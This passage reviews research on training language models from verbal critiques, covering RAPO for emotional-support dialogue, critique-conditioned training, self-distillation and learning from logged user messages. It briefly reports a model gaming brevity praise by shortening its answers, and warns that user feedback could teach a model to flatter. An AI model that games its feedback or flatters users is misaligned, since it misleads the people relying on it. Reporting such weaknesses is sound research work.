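Every interval includes zero, so no single comparison rules out chance, but RAPO leads in all six. Across both tasks, it beat the version without critiques 40 times and lost 24 times. If the two were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The result is therefore some evidence that critiques help, but the data are consistent with an effect anywhere from negligible to large. About 140 dialogues per comparison would give an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 18 points.

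### Critiques in place of scores

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, went further and trained on critiques instead of scores. In their example, "redundant but correct" and "compact but has many typos" could both become a score of 0.8. They train the model to reproduce each reply when given the question and the critique that the reply received. Bad replies are useful too, since they teach the model what kind of answer attracts which criticism. At test time, the prompt includes a favourable critique, such as "correct and clear", and the model writes an answer to match. In the ideal case,

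π(y | x, c) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × P(c | x, y)

so a reply y to question x becomes more probable the more likely it is to earn the critique c. In a second stage, the model answers new questions under favourable critiques, receives fresh critiques of those answers and trains on them.

Across five mathematics benchmarks, this method raised Qwen2.5-7B from 27.0% to 38.7%, compared with 38.4% for GRPO. GPT-5-nano produced both the critiques and the scores for GRPO in the same response, so this is a good test of critiques against scores, and the two worked about equally well. The method still relies partly on scores, because Luo and colleagues used them to decide which critiques counted as favourable.

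The content of the critiques mattered. In a smaller training setup, critiques in the style of a professional reviewer gave 35.3%, compared with 32.8% for vaguer ones in the style of an ordinary user. Critiques that praised brevity made training unstable, because the model wrote shorter answers, received more praise and shortened them again. Luo and colleagues tested only single answers and left conversations for future work.

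### Wrong critiques, cost and the simulated user

The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that models trained on full critiques may learn to follow them even when they are wrong. RAPO's design can lead to some errors of this kind because the judge has to describe the weaknesses of every reply, and training always uses the critique of the lowest-scoring one, even if all four are good. Suppose all four replies ask a sensible question. The judge might criticize the lowest-scoring one for offering no practical help, and the policy would learn to add tips. The small weight on critiques and a cap on the distillation loss limit the damage. But the GRPO scores come from the same judge, so a mistaken preference can affect both signals.

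Some errors may arise when the judge interprets the user's reaction. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026), on training agents, notes that feedback shows what an action led to but not what action would have been better. If the simulated user answers "ok, thanks", the judge has to infer whether the reply was too cold, too long or too early. If it guesses wrong, the teacher still receives that guess as a confident instruction.

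RAPO also looks only one message ahead, so it can miss the value of an opening question whose benefit appears several turns later. A possible remedy is the method in *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026), which condenses the later course of an interaction into feedback on each turn and then uses self-distillation. On three agent benchmarks, it matched or beat GRPO with one eighth as many trial runs. A version for support conversations could condense the remaining messages in the same way, but the simulated user would then have to be realistic for many messages instead of one.

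RAPO's training for emotional support took about 13 hours on eight A100 GPUs, 44% longer than CPO's 9 hours. Both methods trained for three epochs, so the comparison doesn't show how well CPO would do with four more hours of training. Having the policy critique itself might reduce the compute used by a large judge. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) tested this on science questions with Qwen3-8B. Self-distillation from the model's own critiques reached 74.9%, and a variant that also trained the teacher reached 78.1%. Those questions have correct answers, so failed attempts are much easier to identify than in emotional support.

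The doubts about whether simulated users behave like real people apply to both the scores and the critiques, because both depend on the simulated reaction. RAPO's training used ESC-Role, a model fine-tuned to play people in distress, and ESC-Eval uses the same model as its test user. EmoHarbor is a more independent test because GPT-4o plays the user. Ye, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare different simulators.

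Messages from real users could replace the simulated ones. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) applied self-distillation to 14,000 logged conversations, using the user's next message as feedback. Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. Unrelated messages did little harm. For example, when a user asked for an email and then asked "What is 27*4?", the advantages for the email were close to zero.

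But the method can't distinguish helpful corrections from attempts to manipulate the model, so users who ask for flattery could teach it to flatter. The logged conversations were also only about 3% of a larger collection, filtered for signs of feedback such as complaints and requests for revision. With unfiltered conversations, the win rate rose only to 50.7%. People in distress may give even less explicit feedback. For example, a user who receives advice too early may just write a shorter message, which gives the teacher much less information than "make this more formal".
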